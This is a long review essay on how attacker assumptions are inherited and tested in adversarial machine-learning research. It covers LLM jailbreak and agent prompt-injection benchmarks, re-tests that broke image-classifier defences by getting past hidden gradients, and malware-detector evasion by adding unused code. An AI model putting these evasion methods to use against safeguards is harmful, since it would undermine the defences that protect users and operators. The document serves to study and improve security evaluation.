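If the database favours well-studied attacks, it makes neglected ones look rarer than they are. Suppose jailbreaks made up 60% of all research but 75% of the database. Other attacks would then make up 40% of the research but only 25% of the database. Iyer and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that such a bias would mean the neglected attacks are even more neglected than their figures suggest.

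In the database, attacks that aim to bypass a model's safety training fell from 92% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. The trend is rough, and the earlier figures come from only 42 papers, but a shift this large suggests that researchers have not simply repeated the goal of the first jailbreak papers.

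### What six benchmarks leave out

Iyer and colleagues also checked which kinds of attack the main benchmarks test. They drew up a 24-cell grid of four targets (bypassing safety training, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service) and six techniques. HarmBench covers four cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo bring the total to six, or 25%. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT cover no additional cells.

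The two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover the same two cells. Both use indirect injection to hijack tools or steal information. HarmBench shares no cells with either, but the paper incorrectly says that none of the three main benchmarks overlap.

The 25% figure also gives every cell equal weight. The six covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types in the grid, because researchers have studied those areas most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, since an attack can be dangerous even if few people have studied it. That is reasonable, but the boundaries between cells are partly arbitrary. The grid lists no attack types for stealing information by indirect injection, probably because each type gets only one cell, even though two of the benchmarks test for it.

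The audit's clearest finding is that none of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service. One published attack made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still giving correct answers. A judge that checks for harmful text would record this as a failed attack, even though the victim would get a much larger bill. Researchers who use one of these benchmarks therefore also adopt its limits on the attacker's goals. The audit doesn't show whether they would have tested other goals without the benchmark.

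The MLCommons benchmark by Maple and colleagues came out after this audit. By design, its attacks come only from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Its scope is so narrow that it would probably not fill any of the empty cells.

### Faults in 72 papers

Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences and found at least one fault in each. Only 38 of the papers studied the security or safety of LLMs themselves.

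Two reviewers independently checked each paper for the nine faults, and then discussed their disagreements. A larger group settled 25 of the 648 decisions. To measure how well the reviewers agreed, the team used a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement score is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.55, so even trained reviewers with written guidelines often read the same paper differently.

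Failing to identify the exact model affected 62 of the 72 papers at least in part, so the finding that every paper had at least one fault is less serious than it sounds.

In an experiment by Evertz and colleagues, the same 16 attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against another. A paper that copied an old baseline result for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" without checking the version could be wrong by a factor of more than three.

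Two other faults bear on inherited assumptions. In 34 papers, the researchers drew conclusions about models they had not tested, and only five of those papers discussed the problem. For example, a team might test a defence on Llama 2 because earlier papers used it, then claim that the defence protects chatbots in general. But a team that assumed an entirely new attacker could make the same mistake. In 15 papers, the researchers relied on labels from LLMs, including LLM judges, without checking them properly, and nine of those papers discussed the problem.

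The remaining six faults, which include poisoned training data, text cut off for length, and poorly chosen prompts, provide little evidence about whether papers copy their attacker assumptions. One of them, overlap between test data and training data, could be relevant if a model had already trained on published attack prompts, but the study doesn't count that case separately.

None of the nine faults concerns the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions or budget. The team published only totals, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so readers can't check whether the defences in the papers with more faults later failed.

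### Studies that record the attacker

The closest thing to a count of copied attacker assumptions comes from research on model stealing. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. Only a small fraction of the papers defined a threat model, and some of those did not follow it in their experiments, so the team had to infer most of the threat models from the experiments.

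Of the 47 papers, 38 used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, but the attackers varied widely. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the attackers into 24 kinds by what each knew about the target. The most common kind appeared in at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the kinds appeared in none. Twelve papers tested whether altered images that fooled the stolen copy would also fool the original model. Their limits on how much an image could be altered ranged from 0.01 to 0.9.

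Papers' use of the same dataset is weak evidence that they assume the same attacker. This may also be true of LLM papers that use AdvBench, but nobody has checked. In model stealing research, the problem looks more like too few shared conventions than papers copying a single threat model.

Two surveys from 2026 classify the attackers in LLM research, but neither records where a paper got its attacker assumptions. *From Models to Services* classifies 120 studies by the type of adversary and its goal. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* distinguishes ten kinds of attacker access, from sending prompts to being an insider.

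Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, traces citation chains through only nine sources, most of them about image classifiers. The paper follows three ideas, such as testing against several types of attack, from the source that introduced them to those that challenged and refined them. It also lists eight assumptions that the sources or their users rely on without testing. Talluri attributes one of these, that a fixed set of attacks is enough to represent safety, to three of the nine sources. This doesn't establish that any of the three took the assumption from another, and nine hand-picked sources can't show how common it is.

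### Tracing a claim to its source

Medical researchers have a better method for following a claim through the literature. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that in a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg mapped every English-language PubMed paper on this belief into a network of 242 papers and 675 citations.

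The belief had gained more authority than the evidence justified because researchers tended not to cite papers that weakened it, papers with no data on the question repeated it, and some citations presented a hypothesis as fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in funded grant applications, where researchers sometimes used them to justify their requests for money.

Others have since used this method. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network of 51 studies of lung surgery for bowel cancer that has spread. A paper that questioned whether the surgery works received only two citations in that network. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* maps 764 documents for a claim about food and 2,926 for one about water. It also counts the citation paths that lead to a document that doesn't make the claim or makes it without citing a source.

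That last measure would work for threat models if researchers checked whether each citation path ends in an argument, rather than in data. For example, citing Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper to justify an attacker who doesn't know the defence would be a path that ends without an argument. But a threat model is partly a choice, unlike a belief about a disease, which is true or false, and researchers can have a good reason to repeat one, such as keeping their results comparable. The measure would also miss settings that spread through shared code, which leaves no citation to follow.

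*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) analysed 43,140 uses of datasets in machine-learning papers. More than half involved datasets introduced by twelve institutions, and from 2015 to 2020 research on particular tasks became increasingly concentrated on a few datasets. Counts of use are better evidence of adoption than counts of mentions. But the study covers machine learning in general, and a dataset doesn't determine how many queries an attacker can make.

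### A study that could answer the question

A direct study would start with a random sample of defence papers, because their claims can later fail. It should not select papers for citing GCG, since that would guarantee finding GCG's influence. Jailbreak and prompt-injection papers would need separate samples for each year.

Two people would then independently read each paper and record the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, permitted actions, and budget, and the judge used. For all five fields, they would record both what the paper states and what its experiments did, because Oliynyk and colleagues found that the two can differ.

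They would also record whether the authors argued for each assumption themselves, borrowed it with a reason, borrowed it to make results comparable, or borrowed it without comment. Standvoss and colleagues' categories for citations in methods sections would help with this. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* offers a standard vocabulary for recording such labels in machine-readable form.

Some borrowing would show up only in the code. If two programs both allow 500 steps, this could be a coincidence, because 500 is a round number. But if both contain the same long list of refusal phrases in the same order, one list probably came from the other, or both came from an earlier program.

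The study would have to record how strong each test is separately from where it came from. Otherwise it would count a paper that borrowed a powerful adaptive attack the same as one that borrowed a list of old prompts, even though only the second has a weak test.

The hardest part is finding out which defences fail. Published attacks are a poor guide, because researchers tend to attack defences that are famous or look easy to break, and a defence that nobody has attacked can seem secure. A separate team should attack every defence in the sample with the same budget, without knowing how the readers had classified the papers. This would be a lot of work, but it is more practical than it was a few years ago because AI agents have already turned 30 jailbreak papers into working code. The team would also need to rebuild defences without public code, since leaving them out could skew the results.

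Suppose, using invented numbers, that a study covers 100 defences. In 60 of the papers, the researchers adopted their attacker assumptions from earlier work without comment, and in the other 40 they gave their own argument for the attacker they assumed. A defence counts as broken if the new attacks succeed more than half the time.

| Type of defence (invented data) | Broken, attacker borrowed | Broken, attacker argued afresh |
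|---|---|---|
| Relies on a model to recognise or resist attacks | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Restricts what the system can do | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All defences | 41 of 60 (68%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

In this example, defences of the same type fail equally often whether or not their attacker was borrowed. The overall failure rate in the bottom row is 23 percentage points higher for defences with borrowed attackers only because researchers who borrow attackers more often build the type of defence that usually fails. A real study would have to compare similar defences and account for the year and the target model.

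It would also need more than 100 papers. In the first row of the example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about −21 to +21 percentage points, so a study of this size could miss quite a large effect of borrowing. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many papers.

Even a clear difference between similar defences would not prove that borrowing caused the failures, because careful researchers may be more likely both to justify their choice of attacker and to build a good defence. A change in a popular benchmark would give better evidence. If its maintainers replaced a static default attack with an adaptive one, researchers who always use the default would run a stronger test without having become more careful. If they then reported much higher attack success rates for similar defences on the same models and tasks, the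 inherited default would be the likely reason that earlier defences had looked strong.

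## How evaluation conventions changed in adversarial-example research

Research on image classifiers shows what can happen to inherited conventions over about ten years. Researchers in that field took a rule about how much an attacker may change an image, and some simple attacks for testing defences, from a few early papers. Between 2017 and 2020, many of them accepted that the simple attacks were not enough, but most still use the rule.

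### The small-change rule

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a neural network classified correctly and altered the pixels so slightly that people usually saw no difference, but the network gave a different answer. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy used such changes to measure classifiers. Since every slightly altered copy should keep the original's label, researchers could test a classifier on a vast number of new images without labeling them by hand.

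To make "small" exact, researchers usually measure the change δ with an lp norm,

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + …)^(1/p),

where δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to individual colour values. With p = 2 this is ordinary distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates, so ‖δ‖∞ is simply the largest change to any one value. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels by 32, with the perturbation bound ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

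Under this limit, the attacker may change every pixel's red, green and blue values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the scale. A red value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128. But an image has 3,072 such values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so a single image has up to about 10^3780 permitted versions.

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Researchers cannot check every permitted change, so they run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack therefore makes robust accuracy look higher than it is, even when researchers agree on which changes are permitted.

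### How a demonstration became a threat model

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that Szegedy's team had no security motive. Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, had proposed the 2014 measurement. According to the critique, the 2014 team intended small changes as a "toy problem" that was easy to evaluate, and hoped a solution would carry over to harder problems. Later researchers called the same small changes a major security concern for real systems.

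Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a random image, may change it by up to a fixed lp distance, and wins if the classifier errs. Many of the papers did not state these rules clearly, so Gilmer's team had to infer them from the experiments, much as Oliynyk's team later did for model stealing.

They then sorted attackers by what they are allowed to submit, and looked for a real situation to match each kind:

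| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | No convincing example found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops the video of a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | Someone on a list of banned people disguises their face while guards watch the entrance |
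| Any input that carries a certain content or payload | A spammer's advertisement, or malware that must still run |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues asked anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of where those rules apply. They had no such example for attackers who must make changes that nobody notices, which was the case closest to the usual rules. An attacker might prefer an unnoticeable change but could usually succeed with an obvious one. Papers often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. That attacker could knock the sign over instead, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

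The lp distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually produces a large lp distance. An attacker may not even need to alter an image, because every classifier gets some ordinary images wrong and the attacker can keep submitting them until one is misclassified. Many defences made this easier by increasing the error rate on ordinary images.

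Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its lp limit. They changed the background freely while leaving the digit readable, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. When they drew lines across the image at random, they needed a median of six tries to cause an error. The defence's original claim covered only small changes, so neither result refutes it, but both show that the claim is little guide to how the defence performs against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable.

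In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accepted that the lp limit does not match real threats well. They defended it as a useful exercise because it defines robustness exactly and because a model that fails against small changes would almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Jailbreak research lacks such an exact definition of robustness.

### Ten detectors and nine defences

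The 2014 paper also introduced an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image in a single step in the direction indicated by the gradient. Its inventors wanted to show that neural networks behave almost linearly, not to build a strong attack, but some later researchers relied on it to test their defences.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from seven papers. They first used a stronger general attack, in which the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and found six methods much less effective than their designers had believed. They then designed an attack against each method and found that five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

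One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5% of the examples from the general attack. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at both the detector and the classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image rose by only about 10%. The most effective detection method switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

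Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers test defenses with strong attacks and against attackers who know the defense, use harder datasets, publish their code and report false-positive rates. They admitted that much of this might seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined had done none of it.

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which make adversarial examples harder to find by following the gradient but don't remove them. Some of these defences used non-differentiable operations, some used randomness, and some used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits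 the original papers had set on the attacker.

They could not refute the claims of the other two defenses, which used adversarial training, where the model learns from adversarial examples. The stronger one, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

### A defence that hid the gradient

Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, shows how a test can miss a weakness. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000, because it is greater than 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6.

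If the attacker raises a value from 0.66 to 0.69, the row of bars stays the same. The slope is zero, which gives an attack that relies on the gradient no direction to follow. But the limit allows a change of about 0.031, so the attacker can raise a value from 0.68 to 0.71, which switches on the seventh bar and changes what the network receives.

The designers knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not work on their encoding, so they built one for it. Under that attack, the model classified 50% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

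In their own results, adversarial examples made on a different model reduced the 80% to 67%. An attacker without access to the defended model therefore did better than one with full access, so the white-box attack must have been weak.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner kept the real encoding when they calculated the model's output, but replaced each step with a ramp when they calculated the gradient. The attack could then use the ramp's slope to estimate which changes to the input would help. Accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0% for the encoding alone, and from 80% to 30% for the encoding with adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% in the same comparison. The encoding had made the adversarially trained model less robust, because the model had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a strong one.

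### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a guide with a checklist based on failures like this one. Among other things, they ask researchers to confirm that larger changes always help the attacker, that attacks with unlimited changes eventually succeed every time, and that attacks that use gradients do better than attacks that don't. A defence that hides its gradients will often fail one of these checks. They also ask researchers to justify any lp limit, and warn them not to follow the list mindlessly, since a useless defence could pass every item.

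A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) suggests the warning was reasonable. It answers the checklist item by item, but its answer on the need for a precise threat model mostly names things the defence does not have, such as a detector or hidden gradients, and doesn't give the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The checklist may have improved the tests, since the researchers included an attack designed for their own model, but filling it in did not produce a clear threat model.

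A year after the guide, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and greatly reduced the accuracy of all of them. Ten of the thirteen papers had already included an adaptive attack, according to Carlini's blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020).

| Re-test | Defences examined | Original papers with adaptive tests | Defences with code available | Result |
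|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors | Close to none | 3 of 10 | All evaded |
| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018 | 9 from one conference | About a third | 4 of 9 | 6 broken, 1 partly broken |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 from three conferences | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13, some on request | All broken at least in part |

The estimates for 2017 and 2018 come from Tramèr and colleagues, who describe the 2020 share as "nearly all". The table shows only a rough trend because each row covers defences selected in a different way, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas. The rise in adaptive testing is probably too large for selection alone to explain.

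One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its designers did this to make the gradient useless, two years after the ICLR study. They assumed that gradient attacks are always stronger than black-box ones, and their black-box test used adversarial examples made on another copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out its abrupt changes. Their attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% with it.

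Another defence looked for images whose scores shifted when it added random noise, with a reported detection rate of 71.4% for attacks at 8/255. Standard attacks tend to leave the model's confidence in the wrong answer either very low or far too high, and both are easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image so that its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Once they had also accounted for the noise, the defence detected none of their attacks.

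"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) reports that researchers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one. An adaptive attack can therefore become a borrowed baseline. The paper suggests that earlier work on breaking defences was partly responsible, because it presented only the attacks that succeeded and not how researchers found them. It therefore explains the reasoning behind its attacks on each of thirteen defences, and concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

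### A standard attack and a leaderboard

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, nevertheless automated much of the testing. They had found that papers whose authors tried to follow the 2019 guide could still test their defences badly. They attributed this to the lack of a reliable test that worked without adjustment for each new defence.

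Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), then the most popular attack. PGD repeatedly steps in the direction of the gradient and pulls the image back inside the limit. The new versions halve the step size when progress stalls, instead of keeping it constant. One of them also maximises a different score, because very large network outputs can cause the gradient to round to zero. On one published defence, dividing the outputs by a constant gave a much more accurate result. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients.

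Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but two models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. This is better evidence than the trend in the table above because the models and limits stayed the same and only the attack changed. The differences therefore show how far the original tests overstated robustness. Croce and Hein also say that most papers relied only on PGD or weaker versions of it, which is relevant to borrowing. Talluri later wrote that the overstatement exceeded 10 points in most cases, but those 13 models are about a quarter of the total at most.

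AutoAttack runs a new search on every model, unlike a fixed list of old jailbreaks, but it isn't redesigned for each defence. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then used it to build a public leaderboard, which had more than 120 evaluations by 2021.

The leaderboard accepts only models that AutoAttack can test reliably, so it excludes defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each input. Croce and colleagues preferred trustworthy results to a complete list, and said they would lift the restrictions if better tests appeared. They also added a warning for models on which Square Attack noticeably improves on the gradient attacks, since this suggests a hidden gradient. They did so after one model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, and 7.4% when they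 gave Square Attack 30 starts instead of one. They invited others to submit adaptive attacks for such models, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

RobustBench was less critical of the limit on pixel changes. It took 8/255 from "thresholds established in the literature", reasoning that such a small change should not alter the correct label. That reason would support 6/255 or 10/255 equally well. The paper acknowledged that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, and it included a leaderboard for naturally occurring image faults. It also planned leaderboards for other threat models once these became widely accepted. This favours the existing threat models, because new ones must gain acceptance without the help of a leaderboard.

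### Where the two conventions stand in 2026

The 8/255 limit is still in use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 models from the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024 and all tested at that limit. The highest robust accuracy was 75.28%, compared with 66.56% for the leader in 2021 and 47% for Madry's model in the 2018 tests. The 2018 figure comes from a different attack and isn't strictly comparable, but the fixed limit lets readers see that adversarial training has improved a great deal.

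Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. An attacker who changes nothing and waits for a mistake, as Gilmer and colleagues imagined, would find about 13 times as many mistakes in the robust model. Part of this difference comes from comparing networks of different designs. Across the whole leaderboard, robust models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 12.0 percentage points, and ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by 7.6. Bunzel notes that papers on robust models rarely report such a gap.

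Some researchers have tried to test models against many kinds of change instead of a single limit. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tests 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 combinations per model. When the attacker could choose the worst combination for the model, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. A model can therefore do well at the 8/255 limit and fail against changes that the limit excludes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks but does not carry over from one threat model to another, the same complaint Gilmer and colleagues had made eight years earlier.

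Nobody appears to have counted adaptive tests since 2020, so it is harder to say how well researchers now test their defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences and others break them, but the latest re-test it cites as evidence is the one by Tramèr and colleagues.

Talluri cites three newer cases. In 2025 one team re-tested defences that use an image generator to clean the input, and found that they collapsed when tested with correct gradients and enough random runs. Another team found that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients at certain settings. A newer attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The problem that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described in 2018 therefore still occurs, and a defence that passes AutoAttack may fail against a newer attack.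 These cases don't show how common weak tests are.

### What drove the change

The public breaks of defences best fit the timing of the change, since adaptive testing rose after the 2017 and 2018 re-tests. Later researchers had clearly learned about hidden gradients. According to Carlini's blog post, the defences that failed in 2020 because they hid gradients came with long arguments that they did not. The re-tests thus changed what researchers wrote more reliably than how well they attacked their own work. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the new standard with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gain attention, but gives no count.

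Much of the evidence comes from a small group. Carlini worked on all three re-tests and on the guide, so the figures for the rise in adaptive testing come from people who had campaigned for it. The evidence that the attacks worked is stronger, because Tramèr and colleagues published their code and the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks succeeded. The designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

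Shared code probably helped change evaluation conventions, because it made breaking a defence much quicker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR defences than testing them. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for every defence they chose. This doesn't show that researchers who share code test their own defences better.

There is less evidence for the effect of the guide. Tramèr and colleagues believe guidelines had a clearly positive effect, but about a third of the ICLR 2018 papers had adaptive tests before the guide appeared, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the breaks it summarised. AutoAttack can't explain the rise in adaptive testing because it came afterwards, but it made a fairly strong test easy to run, and the leaderboard gave researchers a reason to run it.

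The case that reviewers caused the change is the weakest. The thirteen defences that failed in 2020 had all passed peer review. Carlini estimated that each major conference received 50 to 100 papers on defences, too many for the available experts, so some papers went to reviewers who could not judge the tests. He also blamed incentives, since a researcher who breaks their own defence after six months of work has nothing to publish. Reviewers may still have pushed some researchers to add adaptive attacks, which someone could check in ICLR's public reviews.

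These pressures were all less effective against the 8/255 limit. An experiment can disprove a claimed accuracy but not a choice of limit, so critics could only argue that the limit was badly chosen, and the researchers who used it often agreed. A new limit would also have made old results incomparable with new ones and put models trained for 8/255 at a disadvantage, whereas anyone can run a stronger attack on old models and keep comparing them. Arthur's model of lock-in would predict that such a rule survives.

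Lock-in may not be the whole explanation, because the critics had no equally convenient replacement. Gilmer and colleagues wanted more research on attackers who are allowed to make any change that preserves an image's content. A program can instantly check whether a pixel's value has changed by more than 8 steps, but it can't easily check whether a heavily altered photograph still shows the same person.

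## How attacker assumptions changed in malware-detection research

Image researchers kept assuming a limit on how much attackers could change pixels, partly because no experiment could prove that assumption wrong. Researchers who applied the same idea to malware detectors faced a stricter test, because they could check whether an altered program still worked.

### A program as a list of features

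Many malware detectors first extract a program's features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls, and often record each as 1 (present) or 0 (absent). The classifier receives only the resulting list. Researchers call the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of real programs the problem space.

Suppose an app earns a criminal money by secretly texting a premium-rate number, and a detector adds up points for four features and flags any app that scores more than 2.

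| Version of the app | Permission to send texts (+1) | Call that sends texts (+3) | Login screen common in harmless apps (−3) | Call that reads the phone's identity number (+2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4, flagged |
| Sending call removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, passes |
| Login screen added on paper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, passes |
| Login screen added to the real app | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3, flagged |

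An attacker who works only with the numbers can easily evade this detector in two ways, by removing the sending call or by adding the login screen. But an app without the sending call can't send texts, so it no longer makes money. Adding the login screen doesn't harm the malware, but if the screen can't work without reading the phone's identity number, no working program matches the third row. *REPLICANT* (2026) explains that changing a 0 to a 1 means adding real code, and changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing something the malware needs.

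The inverse feature-mapping problem is the problem of finding a program that fits a chosen list of features. It hardly arises with images, because an attacker can set each pixel separately and still have an image, but it does arise with financial records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan application in which total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt. Changing only one of these numbers, even slightly, makes the record invalid.

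### Twenty changed features

In an early attack on malware detectors, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted a method from image research that had fooled a classifier of handwritten digits up to 97% of the time. They trained neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, described by 545,333 yes/no features. DREBIN is also the name of a detector built on those features.

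Grosse and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network and repeatedly adds whichever feature does most to make the app look harmless. To keep the malware working, they let the attacker only add lines to the manifest, a file in which an app declares its components and permissions. They reasoned that an extra line there would not interfere with anything the app does. They counted an attack as successful if the network then classified the malware as harmless, which happened for 35% to 84% of the malware, depending on the network.

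They also limited the size of the change, as in image research, but measured it differently. A yes/no feature can only change by 1, so a limit on the largest single change would be useless. Instead, they allowed at most 20 features to change. An average malicious app in the collection has 62 features, so it would still have an unremarkable number after 20 additions.

This reason is more specific than the one image researchers usually gave for 8/255, but the limit no longer served the same purpose. A small change to an image is supposed to preserve what the image shows. In malware, removing one essential call can break the program, while adding hundreds of unused features may leave its behaviour intact. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) also notes that malware must keep its function but doesn't strictly need to resemble the original program. A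 detector that withstands 20 additions may therefore fail against an attacker who makes 50.

Other researchers continued to attack lists of features. In *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, Park and Yener (2020) complained that many proposed attacks produced only a description of what an evasive file should look like, not actual malware.

### Four constraints on a real program

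Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an attack on real objects has to specify. They describe the altered program's features as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where z is the original program, x its features, T the changes made to the program, and φ the step that turns a program into features. The attacker wanted the change δ. The rest, η, consists of side-effect features, which appear only because the program has to remain valid. In the invented example, the call that reads the phone's identity number is a side-effect feature.

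Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone designing such an attack should state four constraints. The last column shows how they met each one in their own attack on Android malware.

| Constraint | What researchers should state | In the Android attack |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which changes the attacker can make | Adding code taken from harmless apps, never removing any |
| Preserved semantics | Which behaviour must survive, and how to test it | The added code never runs, so the malware should behave as before |
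| Plausibility | What must look normal to a person inspecting the program | Nearly all the added code comes from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Which routine clean-up steps the attack must survive | Analysis tools should not be able to recognise the added code as unused |

These constraints exposed weaknesses in earlier attacks. The 2016 attack added entries to the app's manifest, which left the malware working, but a defender could detect and remove permissions the app never uses. Another Android attack broke most of the apps it changed.

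Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. Feature-space tests are still useful because if no permitted change to the feature list fools a detector, no real program can fool it either. But this holds only when the permitted changes include everything an attacker could do to a program, and a limit of 20 feature changes rules out many real programs.

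Sec-SVM, a hardened version of the DREBIN detector, shows why this matters. Like the invented detector, DREBIN gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. Sec-SVM spreads the weight more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. Its designers measured its robustness by counting the changed features.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested DREBIN and its hardened version, Sec-SVM, on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM detected 4,108, so Sec-SVM missed almost a third of the malware even without an attack.

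They then altered the malware that each detector had caught. Every app they managed to build evaded detection, even when it had to score well inside the harmless range. Errors in a code-analysis tool stopped them from building 10.5% to 26.7% of the apps, so 73.3% to 89.5% of all attempts succeeded. Changing an app's code usually took less than 100 seconds.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features than DREBIN did. But an attacker who copies whole pieces of code adds many features at once, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in size and complexity from those that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

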